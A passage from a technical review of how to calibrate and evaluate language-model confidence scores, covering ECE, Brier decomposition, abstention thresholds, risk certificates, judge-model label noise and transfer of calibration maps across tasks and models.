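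| Average estimate | Answers | True answers | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 0.20 | 20 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The expected calibration error averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $N$ answers, with accuracy $\text{acc}_b$ and average estimated probability $\text{conf}_b$. Here the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.07.

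The measured ECE depends on the bins. Wide bins can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose half the answers in a bin have an estimate of 0.62 and an accuracy of 0.52, while the other half have an estimate of 0.68 and an accuracy of 0.78. Both halves are off by 0.10, but the bin's average estimate and accuracy are both 0.65, so its gap is zero. Narrow bins can show errors that don't exist, because each bin holds few answers and its accuracy varies by chance. If a perfectly calibrated map gives 200 answers probabilities near 0.7, and ten bins hold 20 answers each, the measured ECE will average about 0.08.

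In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), the expected calibration error of a model's published confidences rose from 0.133 with five equal-width bins to 0.156 with twenty. But under all five binning rules, temperature scaling had a lower error than isotonic regression, and both improved on the published confidences.

Clustered scores make the problem worse. According to *Rescaling confidence* (2026), the ECE of GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, differs by up to 13% between 10 and 20 bins. The model mostly states values such as 90, 95 and 100, so moving a bin boundary can put many answers in a different bin. Averages of token probabilities often cluster near 1, so equal-width bins would put most answers in a single bin. Bins with equal numbers of answers avoid this. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*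 (2026) uses ECESweep, a method that keeps adding bins as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next.

### The three parts of the Brier score

The Brier score, the mean squared difference between estimate and outcome, needs no bins. Splitting it into parts is easiest when the estimates take only a few values. Let $w_k$ be the share of answers with estimate $p_k$, and let $q_k$ be their accuracy. Their average squared error is

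$$q_k(1-p_k)^2 + (1-q_k)p_k^2 = (p_k-q_k)^2 + q_k(1-q_k).$$

Averaging over all groups and rearranging the last term, as *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) does step by step, gives

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (p_k-q_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (q_k-\bar z)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar z(1-\bar z)}_{\text{base rate}},$$

where $\bar z$ is the overall share of true answers. The calibration term is zero if every estimate matches the accuracy of its group. Resolution measures how far the groups' accuracies spread around the overall accuracy, so more is better. The base-rate term depends only on how often the model is right.

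If every answer in the table has its bin's average estimate, the reliability, resolution and uncertainty terms are 0.007, 0.036 and 0.230, and the Brier score is 0.201. A perfect calibration map would remove only the 0.007. Raising the resolution would require an underlying score that better separates true answers from false ones.

In the TruthfulQA run of Xu and colleagues, 86 of 817 answers were correct. If every answer gets the same estimate, 0.105, the calibration term is zero, and the resolution is also zero because there is only one group. The Brier score is then the base-rate term, 0.105 × 0.895 = 0.0942. TRACE, TRACE+ and the 19 baselines all scored between 0.091 and 0.094, although their AUROCs ranged from 0.435 to 0.661. A reader who saw only the Brier scores might conclude that all the methods were equally good, or that all were excellent.

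Such results are easier to read as a Brier skill score, which is the improvement over the constant divided by the constant's own score. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports this score, and for TRACE+ on TruthfulQA it is only about 3%. If TRACE+ is well calibrated there, its resolution, which is the variance of the calibrated probabilities, is about 0.003. The probabilities would then have a standard deviation of about 0.06 around an average of 0.105, so hardly any answer would get a probability high enough for a person to rely on.

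Brier scores from different tasks are hard to compare for the same reason. TRACE+ had a lower Brier score on TruthfulQA than on SVAMP (0.091 versus 0.124), but it ranked the SVAMP answers far better. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) applies the decomposition to language models' ratings of their own work and leaves out the base-rate term when comparing those ratings.

### Good calibration with poor ranking

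*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six methods of detecting false answers on 600 answers from four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The table shows four of the methods. Self-evaluation has the model rate its own claims, self-consistency measures agreement among five sampled answers, and the entailment check uses a separate model to judge whether evidence supports the claims.

| Method | ECE | AUROC |
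|---|---|---|
| Self-evaluation | 0.390 | 0.688 |
| Self-consistency | 0.372 | 0.638 |
| Entailment check | 0.368 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy, reversed | 0.083 | 0.527 |

Semantic entropy has by far the lowest calibration error, but its AUROC, with a standard error of about 0.02, is barely distinguishable from chance. Cherif obtained this AUROC only after reversing the score, having found that correct answers tended to have higher entropy than false ones. Replacing a score $s$ with $1 - s$ generally changes the ECE, although Cherif writes that the reversal has no effect on calibration.

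Semantic entropy's probabilities could be about right overall but badly wrong on each question set. The models got 93% of the TruthfulQA questions wrong, 74% of the Natural Questions, and only 2.5% of the science questions from ARC-Challenge. Semantic entropy ranks the pooled answers almost at random, so it can hardly separate these sets and probably gives a similar average risk for all three. This weighs against Cherif's suggestion that semantic entropy, being better calibrated, may be more useful than self-evaluation when a system weighs risks.

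Self-consistency's error is easier to correct. Most of its risk scores lay between 0.05 and 0.20, but 39% to 69% of the answers with those scores were false. Because the scores are too low almost everywhere, a fitted map could correct most of the error without losing its better ranking of answers.

High accuracy can also make a nearly useless score look well calibrated. In Shen's experiments, Gemma3-12B answered 89.2% of the ARC-Challenge questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.051 after Platt scaling, but the AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.509, barely better than chance.

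### Choosing a threshold from costs

Suppose a correct answer is worth $v_c$, a wrong one $v_w$ and an abstention $v_a$. If an answer is true with probability $p$, giving it is worth $p v_c + (1-p) v_w$ on average. This exceeds $v_a$ when

$$p > \frac{v_a - v_w}{v_c - v_w}.$$

If a wrong answer costs 10, an abstention costs 2 because a person has to look the matter up, and a correct answer costs nothing, the threshold is (−2 + 10)/10 = 0.8. Several published scoring rules are special cases:

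| Scoring rule | Correct | Wrong | Abstain | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai and colleagues, target 75% | 1 | −3 | 0 | 0.75 |
| The same target with credit for abstaining | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, target 85% | 0.15 | −0.85 | 0 | 0.85 |

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt, with a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer at a confidence target of $t$. Their preprint lists a penalty of 2 for a 75% target, which would put the threshold at 67%. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) corrects the penalty to 3 and also tests prompts that use the version with credit for abstaining. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) multiplies Kalai and colleagues' rule by $1-t$, which leaves the incentive unchanged.

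*Answer or Abstain* (2026) connects these rules to Chow's 1970 work. On a yes-or-no question, the more likely answer always has a probability of at least one half, so abstaining can be worthwhile only if the threshold is above one half.

The formula requires correct probabilities. Suppose the map returns 0.85 for a group of answers of which only 70% are true. Because 0.85 is above the threshold of 0.8, the system gives these answers, with an average loss of 3, when abstaining would have limited the loss to 2. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) therefore calibrates its estimates before applying the threshold.

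### Coverage and selective risk

Many organizations find it easier to name a tolerable error rate than a cost for each mistake. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are false. A risk–coverage curve plots one against the other at every threshold. For the eight answers used in earlier examples, with scores from 1 to 8 and labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, the points are:

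| Lowest accepted score | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.5% | 0% |
| 7 | 25% | 50% |
| 6 | 37.5% | 33% |
| 5 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 62.5% | 40% |
| 3 | 75% | 33% |
| 2 | 87.5% | 43% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |

Raising the threshold does not always lower the risk. With a risk limit of 25%, the system could accept the top answer alone or the top four, but not the top two or three. Shen therefore uses the lowest threshold that meets the limit, which gives the highest coverage.

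*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) proves that if the overall error rate $\mu$ is above the limit $\alpha$, a system must abstain on at least $(\mu-\alpha)/(1-\alpha)$ of the cases, whatever score it uses. It reaches this minimum by keeping all the true answers and adding false ones until they make up a share $\alpha$ of the answers it keeps. For the TruthfulQA run with 86 correct answers, a limit of 20% means abstaining on at least 87% of the questions, even with a perfect ranking.

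A strictly increasing calibration map leaves both the ROC curve and the risk–coverage curve unchanged, but it makes the threshold interpretable. A cut-off of 0.5 on raw safe mass gives little indication of how many accepted answers are false. After calibration, with a cut-off of 0.8, each accepted answer has an estimated probability of at least 0.8 of being true, so the selective risk should be at most 20%.

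The actual risk is usually well below one minus the cut-off, since many accepted answers have probabilities far above the cut-off, so a cost-based threshold and a risk limit lead to different decisions. Suppose half the answers have a probability of 0.95 and the other half 0.70. Accepting everything gives a selective risk of 17.5%, which satisfies a 20% limit. A cost-based threshold of 0.8 would still reject the second half, because accepting those answers does more harm than good on average.

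Phillips and colleagues use the target calibration error to summarize how well a system follows stated limits on its error rate. For each limit from 5% to 30%, they choose the threshold on one set of answers so that the observed error rate is within the limit, then measure the error rate on a test set. The target calibration error is the average gap between the limit and the test error rate.

### Certificates for a risk limit

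An observed error rate below the limit may be luck, especially when the system accepts few calibration answers. A Clopper–Pearson bound allows for this. If $k$ of the $n$ accepted calibration answers are false, the upper bound $U$ is the error rate at which so few errors would occur with probability $\delta$:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j} U^j (1-U)^{n-j} = \delta$$

If none of the $n$ accepted answers is wrong, this becomes $(1-U)^n = \delta$. For 29 accepted answers and $\delta = 0.05$, $U$ is 0.098, so the selective risk is below about 10% with 95% confidence. Over many calibration sets, the bound would be lower than the true risk at most 5% of the time. Lowering the bound to 5% would require 59 accepted answers with no errors.

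*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) also considers Hoeffding's inequality, which has a simpler formula but is often looser for small samples. For 29 answers with no errors, Hoeffding's bound is 23%.

When a sample is small, a single answer can determine whether an abstention policy meets its error limit. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) compares four policies for Gemma 2 2B, with a 50% limit on wrong answers. One policy made 6 errors in 22 accepted answers and passed with an upper bound of 47%, while another made 7 and failed with an upper bound of 52%.

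The calculation assumes a threshold fixed in advance. Trying many thresholds and keeping the one with the best coverage raises the chance that at least one passes by luck. The usual correction divides $\delta$ by the number of candidates $M$. The chance of certifying any threshold whose risk exceeds the limit is then at most $M \times \delta/M = \delta$. With 20 candidates, a risk limit of 10% requires 57 accepted answers without an error instead of 29. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) applies this correction to reasoning models and, like *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention*, issues no certificate if every candidate fails.

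Shen used it with 200 calibration questions and $\delta = 0.05$. At a 20% risk limit, three of the 22 combinations of model and task got a certificate:

| Model and task | Coverage | Selective risk on test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC-Challenge | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Challenge | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% |

On ARC-Challenge, the certificates mostly show that the models were already accurate. Without abstaining, Qwen2.5-14B would have been wrong 8.2% of the time. Abstention made a substantial difference only on TruthfulQA, where a calibrated confidence threshold of 0.702 lowered the error rate from 21.5% to 14.2%. The calibration map lowered a stated confidence of 100% to 0.94, which was high enough for the system to answer. It lowered 90% to 0.696, so the system deferred a legal question about domestic violence, which the model had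 answered wrongly.

No combination was certified at a 10% error limit. With 20 candidate thresholds, about the average number of confidence levels in Shen's data, a system that accepts all 200 answers can make at most 8 errors (4%) and still be certified. The most accurate model had twice that error rate. An even chance of certifying a system with an 8.2% error rate at the 10% limit would require roughly 2,000 labelled answers.

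A model can fail to get a certificate even when its risk is below the target. Gemma3-12B was wrong on only 10.8% of the ARC-Challenge test questions but got no certificate for a 20% risk target. With 20 candidates and all 200 answers accepted, certification would allow at most 24 errors, and a model with Gemma's error rate would exceed that about a quarter of the time.

Shen used the same 200 answers to fit the Platt map and to choose the threshold. This is legitimate because a strictly increasing map preserves the order of the raw scores, and that order determines which groups of answers a threshold can accept. This reasoning does not apply to isotonic regression, which uses the labels to merge scores.

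### When the system has to act

Some systems have no person to defer to when they are uncertain. Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, study models that return a probability for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to allow a message or discard a document. When uncertain, the system takes a cautious default action, such as blocking the message. The risk is the share of allowed messages that are harmful. For question answering, the corresponding risk is the share of given answers that are false, and the default might be to look the matter up.

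The comparison covered three ways of setting the threshold, with risk limits from 5% to 50%. The simplest takes the model's probabilities as correct and allows everything with a predicted risk below the limit. The second picks a threshold whose observed risk on calibration data is within the limit. The third is Learn Then Test, which, as used here, tries thresholds in an order fixed in advance and stops at the first one that fails a binomial test. Each test can use the full $\delta$, because a threshold that is too risky can be certified only if the first such threshold in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most $\delta$.

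Each of the 47 combinations of model and dataset was tested at six limits, which gives 282 settings. The table covers the settings in which a rule allowed at least one test case.

| Rule | Settings | Test risk above the limit | Average excess, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the stated probability | 250 | 42.0% | 7.09 |
| Observed risk within the limit | 209 | 51.7% | 1.17 |
| Learn Then Test | 153 | 7.8% | 0.10 |

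The rule based on observed risk exceeded the limit about half the time, as expected if it chooses thresholds just inside the limit and leaves no margin for chance. Its violations were mostly small, but trusting the stated probabilities led to much larger ones. On one moderation dataset, 60.9% of the prompts that a model called Span-01 allowed were harmful, when the limit was 15%. Trusting the probabilities could also be too cautious. On another dataset, a model called Jev allowed 68.7% of harmless prompts this way at a risk of 3.3%, while Learn Then Test allowed 96.8% at a risk of 12.8%.

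Messoudi and Mansar show why a low ECE does not prevent such failures. The risk among accepted cases equals their average stated risk plus their average calibration error, whereas ECE averages the error over all cases. If the average error is 0.02 overall and the system accepts 10% of cases, the average error among those accepted can be as large as 0.20.

Good ranking can matter more than low ECE for getting a certified threshold. On a document-filtering task, a small open model had an ECE of 0.051 and an AUROC of 0.599. Fine-tuning worsened its ECE to 0.160 but raised its AUROC to 0.810. With a 15% limit, only the fine-tuned version got a certified threshold, which removed half of the irrelevant documents.

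Learn Then Test had a low violation rate partly because it certified no threshold in 129 of the 282 settings, where the system always took the default action. At a limit of 5%, only 10 of the 47 combinations got a usable threshold. Messoudi and Mansar set $\delta$ at 0.10, so even a threshold with no errors needed at least 45 accepted calibration cases to pass at the 5% limit.

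## Wrong labels, new tasks and new models

A calibration map learns to predict its labels. If a judge model supplied them, the map estimates the chance that the judge would call the answer true, which can differ from the chance that it is true. The map is also fitted to one model and one kind of question, and its probabilities can be far off when either changes.

### What a map learns from imperfect labels

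Suppose a labeller rejects a share $a$ of the true answers and accepts a share $b$ of the false ones. An answer that is true with probability $p$ then gets the label "true" with probability

$$\tilde p = p(1-a) + (1-p)\,b.$$

If the judge rejects 10% of true answers and accepts 20% of false ones, an answer with $p = 0.9$ has $\tilde p = 0.81 + 0.02 = 0.83$. A map fitted perfectly to the judge's labels therefore returns 0.83 for a group in which 90% of the answers are true, and 0.27 for a group in which only 10% are true. With these error rates, its output should always stay between 0.2 and 0.9, however informative the score is.

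A test on answers marked by the same judge cannot reveal this. The judge also accepts 83% of the test answers in the first group, so the reliability diagram looks perfect. A system that answers only when the predicted probability is above 0.85 would decline these questions, although 90% of its answers to them would have been true.

If the error rates are known and are the same at every score, one can reverse the formula:

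$$p = \frac{\tilde p - b}{1 - a - b}$$

People have to check some answers to estimate $a$ and $b$. If they check 100 true and 100 false answers, the corrected value of 0.90 in the example has a standard error of about 0.04. The error rates may also vary with the score. A judge that makes the same factual errors as the model will accept false answers most often where the model's confidence is highest, so a single value of $b$ corrects too little at high scores.

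### Random errors and errors tied to length

Label errors affect AUROC too. Let $u$ be the share of answers labelled true that really are true, and $v$ the share of answers labelled false that really are true. If the errors are unrelated to the score once we know whether an answer is true, working through the four kinds of pairs gives

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = \tfrac12 + (u - v)\left(\text{AUROC} - \tfrac12\right).$$

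With the error rates above and equal numbers of true and false answers, $u$ is 0.82 and $v$ is 0.11, so a real AUROC of 0.85 is measured as 0.75. If only 10% of the answers are true, most of those the judge accepts are false, and the same score's AUROC is measured as 0.61. In both cases, a better score still ranks above a worse one. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) calls a measurement with such errors unbiased. This is right in the sense that the errors favour no method, but they still move the measured values towards 0.5.

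Errors that depend on something the score also measures are worse, because they can change which method looks best. Suppose half of the answers are true, half are long, and length is unrelated to truth. The labeller wrongly rejects 60% of the long true answers and labels all the others correctly. Ranking shorter answers higher now has a measured AUROC of 0.66, although its real AUROC is 0.5. A useful score that is unrelated to length and has a real AUROC of 0.75 would have a measured AUROC of 0.69. The labelling errors have reduced its lead over ranking by length from 0.25 to 0.03.

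Santilli and colleagues found this pattern when they compared eight uncertainty methods under seven ways of labelling answers, across four models and four datasets. Several of the labelling methods count shared words, which tends to favour short answers. Answer length alone was competitive with proper uncertainty methods when labels came from word overlap or embedding similarity, but it ranked last when labels came from judge models. On 450 answers, each checked by four people, the judge models agreed with the human verdicts more than the other labelling methods did.

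*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) likewise concludes that overlap-based labels overstate how well methods detect false answers, and that answer length can detect them as well as complex detectors do. It uses a judge model as the standard of comparison, so the judge's errors affect its results. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) reports that two families of overlap measures, BLEU and ROUGE, disagree substantially with each other and with judge models. A researcher could raise a favoured detector's rank by choosing the labelling method that suits it.

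The choice of labelling rule can affect results even when both rules are reasonable. For Qwen2.5-7B on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, Qiao and colleagues report that perplexity has an AUROC of 0.336 under one rule and 0.468 under the other. The AUROC of their own score stayed at 0.67, so its lead over perplexity shrank from 0.34 to 0.20.

### How far judge models agree with people

The instructions to a judge model must define what counts as a true answer. Suppose the reference answer is "Paris" and the model writes "Paris, which lies on the Seine". A judge instructed to accept only what the reference supports will reject this answer because the reference does not mention the river, while a judge instructed to look for false claims will accept it. The first instruction penalizes correct detail. Longer answers tend to contain more such detail, so a judge's errors can also depend on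 answer length.

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) tested both instructions on 900 answers that a person had labelled for factual correctness. The answers came from three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A second person labelled 300 of them, and the two people's labels agreed with a Cohen's κ of 0.81 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect). All the automatic methods agreed substantially less well with the human labels. For most pairs of judge and answering model, asking whether an answer was factually correct, rather than whether the reference supported it, brought the labels closer to the human ones and reduced the number of answers wrongly rejected. Results for two frontier judges indicated that a more capable model is not necessarily less biased.

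Chauhan and colleagues report much better agreement. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared short answers with reference answers. Its verdicts matched those of two people on 98.8% and 96.2% of 400 answers, and the two people agreed with each other on 97.5%. If the judge mislabeled 4% of correct answers and 4% of incorrect ones, a true probability of 0.90 would appear as 0.87, a tolerable error. However, the people also compared the answers with the references, so the result shows only that the judge applied this standard reliably. The standard itself may still give wrong labels when an answer adds details or the reference is wrong.

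Judges disagree far more on TruthfulQA, where answers are longer and the questions invite misconceptions. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) used three judge models to mark the same stored answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct to all 817 questions. An answer passed if the judge found it both truthful and informative. Llama then criticized and revised its answers, and the judges marked the revisions too.

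| Judge | Original answers passed | Change after revision | Shorter revisions | Longer revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 61.1% | +3.1 | −1.0 | +7.1 |
| Qwen-235B | 50.9% | +2.7 | +1.6 | +4.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 39.4% | −3.9 | 0.0 | −7.4 |

The changes are in percentage points. Self-criticism appears to help under two judges and to do harm under the third. The disagreement comes almost entirely from the 408 revisions that were longer than the original answer. Sun suggests that a strict judge is more likely to fail a longer text because a single false claim is enough to fail it. So even the judges that Santilli and colleagues recommend as the least length-biased option can differ in how they treat length.

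On the original answers and those of another decoding method, Astra's marks matched the stored Llama marks only 67.6% of the time, with a κ of 0.38. When the Llama judge marked the answers again, it gave the same mark 94.5% of the time, so random variation explains little of the gap. The two newer judges also agreed only moderately with each other, with a κ of 0.49 for truthfulness. Astra is the most capable of the three, but without human labels we cannot tell whether it caught real errors or applied a stricter standard.

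The choice of judge affects calibration more than the choice of map does. A map perfectly calibrated to the Llama marks must give the original answers an average probability of 0.61. Its ECE against Astra's marks would be at least 0.22, the gap between 0.61 and Astra's pass rate.

The same problem affects the TruthfulQA results for TRACE. Xu and colleagues counted only 10.5% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers as correct, while the Llama judge in Sun's study passed 76.1% of the same model's answers to the same questions. Prompts and decoding settings can explain some of the difference, but hardly all of it. In Valjakka and colleagues' sample, people judged about 69% of the TruthfulQA answers from three models of similar size to be correct. If that were also the real accuracy in the TRACE experiment, at least 85% of the true answers would have been labeled incorrect. The low AUROCs on this benchmark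 may therefore be partly due to wrong labels.

### A benchmark with every correct answer in first place

Correct labels do not help if the format of the questions reveals the answer. Shen found that the correct option came first in all 817 items of the study's multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, so a program that always picks the first option would score 100%. After Shen shuffled the options, the same program scored 24.8%.

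Many models choose answers in a particular position more often than others. If a model tends to choose the first option and the correct answer is usually listed first, the model looks more accurate than it is, and a calibration map fitted on those questions will give probabilities that are too high. A held-out test set with the same fault would not reveal the error. One can catch the fault before fitting by counting how often each position is correct, and shuffle the options if the counts are uneven.

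### Moving a map to another task or model

A map can fail on new questions even with perfect labels. Ma and colleagues fitted isotonic maps to the average probability of the answer tokens, then applied them unchanged to another dataset or model. The table shows the ECE for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

| Map fitted on | Applied to | No map | Moved map | Map fitted on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
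| Llama, GSM8K | Llama, GSMHard | 0.622 | 0.413 | 0.064 |
| Llama, GSMHard | Llama, GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.355 | 0.056 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, GSMHard | 0.298 | 0.264 | 0.077 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Qwen, GSM8K | 0.062 | 0.304 | 0.019 |
| Llama, GSMHard | Qwen, GSMHard | 0.298 | 0.113 | 0.077 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Llama, GSMHard | 0.622 | 0.095 | 0.064 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Llama, GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.624 | 0.056 |

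Maps fitted on GSM8K, the easier dataset, improved calibration on GSMHard, but maps fitted on GSMHard made it worse on GSM8K. The difference in accuracy explains most of this asymmetry. Llama solved 82% of the GSM8K problems and 35% of the GSMHard ones, with token probabilities close to 1 on both. Almost any map that lowers the estimates will help on GSMHard, but one that lowers them to suit an accuracy of 35% makes them far too low on GSM8K. The improvements on GSMHard therefore do not show that the maps transfer well. The map fitted on GSM8K left an error of 0.413 on GSMHard, over six times that of a map fitted on GSMHard itself.

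The last row is the most striking because the map raised the ECE by 0.458 even though it was fitted on the same dataset. The reported ECE and Brier score together imply that it gave nearly every Llama answer a probability of about 0.20, although 82% were correct. A likely reason is that nearly all of Qwen's scores were very close to 1, and the few slightly lower ones came mainly from wrong answers. The map would then have assigned low probabilities to slightly lower scores, which are normal for Llama. Temperature scaling fitted on Qwen pushed Llama's probabilities close to zero and raised the ECE to 0.824.

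Ranking transfers better. Xu and colleagues fitted TRACE+ on three of their four tasks and tested it on the fourth.

| Unseen task | TRACE+, AUROC | Best baseline, AUROC | TRACE+, Brier score | Best baseline, Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLQA | 0.814 | 0.813 | 0.347 | 0.264 |
| SVAMP | 0.842 | 0.843 | 0.140 | 0.144 |
| TriviaQA | 0.832 | 0.835 | 0.169 | 0.182 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.659 | 0.644 | 0.212 | 0.137 |

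The AUROCs are within about 0.02 of what TRACE+ reached when fitted on the task itself. The Brier scores remain good on SVAMP and TriviaQA but not on MLQA or TruthfulQA. On MLQA, giving every answer a probability of 0.5 would have scored 0.25, better than either method. On TruthfulQA, a Brier score of 0.212 means the probabilities were typically off by about 0.35.

Chauhan and colleagues found similarly stable rankings for learned combinations of scores. When they trained on one dataset and tested on another from the same field, such as mathematics, AUROC fell by at most 0.03. They did not test transfer between fields or between models.

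Thresholds transfer to new tasks about as poorly as probabilities do. Shen chose thresholds on ARC-Challenge to keep the error rate within 20%, then used them on TruthfulQA. All five models exceeded the limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Fitting a separate temperature for each task cut the excess for Gemma3-12B from 12.6 points to 0.9, but the model then answered only 35% of the questions instead of 99%. For Llama3.1-8B the excess stayed near 30 points, because its stated confidence barely separates right from wrong answers on this task, and rescaling cannot change that.

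Shen also compared temperatures fitted at three levels of detail. Across 14 combinations of model and task, the average ECE was 0.157 with one temperature for all combinations, 0.155 with one per task, and 0.072 with one per combination. Shen concludes that knowing the model halves the error and knowing the task adds almost nothing. But the comparison doesn't include one temperature per model across tasks, so it can't separate the effect of the model from that of the task. The best temperature for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.97 on ARC-Challenge and 8.94 on TruthfulQA, which suggests that the task matters a great deal once the model is fixed.

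### Correcting for a changed share of true answers

Xu and colleagues attribute the poor Brier scores on unseen tasks to different shares of correct answers. If that is the only difference, a simple correction removes it. Let $m$ be the share of true answers in the calibration set. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer with score $r$ is true are

$$\frac{P(z=1 \mid r)}{P(z=0 \mid r)} = \frac{P(r \mid z=1)}{P(r \mid z=0)} \cdot \frac{m}{1-m}.$$

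On a new task with a share $m'$ of true answers, only the last factor changes. The new odds are therefore the old odds multiplied by

$$k = \frac{m'/(1-m')}{m/(1-m)}.$$

For example, an estimate of 0.80 from a calibration set in which half of the answers were true has odds of 4 to 1. If only 10% of answers are true on the new task, $k$ is 1/9, the odds become 4/9, and the probability falls to about 0.31. On the log-odds scale, the correction adds the same constant, here −2.20, to every estimate. In Platt scaling this changes only the intercept, so the ranking stays the same.

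A rough calculation shows how much this correction might help in the experiment of Ma and colleagues. The map that moved from GSM8K to GSMHard had an error of 0.413 at an accuracy of 35%. It would have about the same error if it gave every answer a probability of 0.76. With $m = 0.82$ and $m' = 0.35$, the correction lowers 0.76 to 0.27, which is 8 percentage points below the accuracy instead of 41 above it.

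The derivation assumes that true answers have the same score distribution on both tasks, and that false answers do too, but new tasks often bring new kinds of error. Suppose 80% of true answers and 20% of false ones had high scores on the old task, which gives the estimate of 0.80 at a base rate of one half. If the new task is full of popular misconceptions, 60% of its false answers may have high scores. At a base rate of 10%, the real probability that a high-scoring answer is true is then 0.13, less than half the corrected estimate of 0.31.

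The correction also requires knowing $m'$. With a hundred labelled answers, an estimated share of 10% has a standard error of 3 percentage points. The correction would turn a probability of 0.80 into 0.23 if the share were 7%, and into 0.37 if it were 13%. One can estimate $m'$ without labels by finding the value at which the corrected probabilities average to $m'$, but this method relies on the same assumption and does not reveal when the assumption is false.

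### Calibration by group

A calibration map can be correct on average but wrong for every type of question. Suppose half the answers with a certain score are about sports and half are about medicine, and 95% of the sports answers are true but only 55% of the medical ones. A single map gives both a probability of 0.75, which is perfectly calibrated overall. A doctor who relies on that number would expect 25% of the medical answers to be false, but 45% are.

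One remedy is to fit a separate map for each group, but this requires groups that do not overlap, and an answer can be medical, long and in French at once. Valentin, Fu and colleagues (2024) point this out in *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs* and use multicalibration, which aims for correct probabilities within each of several overlapping groups. A typical algorithm finds a group and a range of estimates in which the average estimate differs from the share of true answers, shifts those estimates so that their average matches that share, and repeats until no large gap is left. The groups must be defined by things the system can observe when it answers, such as topic, language or length.

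Fitting a separate map for each group requires more labels, since 200 labelled answers split evenly across five groups leave only 40 per map. Platt scaling with one slope for all groups and a separate intercept for each is a compromise, because each group adds only one number to estimate. This suits groups that differ mainly in accuracy. If the score ranks answers well in one group and badly in another, the slopes have to differ too.

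Separate maps can also raise the pooled AUROC without improving the ranking within any group, as in the earlier example of two pooled tasks.

### When to refit

A new model needs a new calibration map, as the move from Qwen to Llama shows, and so does a model that its provider has updated without changing its name. Sun notes that a provider's model name can refer to different versions over time, and this also applies to judge models.

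A new prompt can change the score without changing whether the answers are true. Suppose the risk score is the sum of surprisals, and the log-odds of truth fall by 1 for each additional nat. An instruction to answer in full sentences adds eight easy tokens with a surprisal of 0.05 each. The sum rises by 0.4, and the estimated probability of truth drops from 0.80 to 0.73, though the answer states the same fact. Shen reworded the prompt for three models and found that accuracy moved by at most four percentage points and overconfidence remained. The general pattern is therefore robust, but Shen does not report whether a map fitted with the old wording still worked with the new one.

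The effect of sampling temperature depends on whether the program records token probabilities before or after applying it. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes them to 0.94 and 0.06. The surprisal of the first token falls from 0.22 to 0.06, so the model appears more confident under the old map. Recording the probabilities before applying the temperature avoids this shift. Even then, a higher temperature makes the model pick unlikely tokens more often, which can change its accuracy and the relation between score and truth. In the experiments of Ma and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B ran at a temperature of 1.0 and Qwen3-4B-Instruct at 0.7, so moving a map between them changed the sampling settings as well as the model.

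Checking the map after a small change takes less work than refitting it. One can label 100 fresh answers and compare the share of true ones with the average estimate. If the map predicts 80% on average and the real share has fallen to 70%, the expected gap is about 2.5 standard errors, so the check will usually give reason to suspect the map. If only the average is off, a new intercept may be enough. Errors in opposite directions, such as estimates that are too high for medicine and too low for sports, can cancel out in the average, so it helps to sample the most important groups separately. A certificate for a risk limit covers only answers from the same distribution as the calibration set, so after a change of model, prompt or task, the threshold has to pass the test again on new labelled answers.
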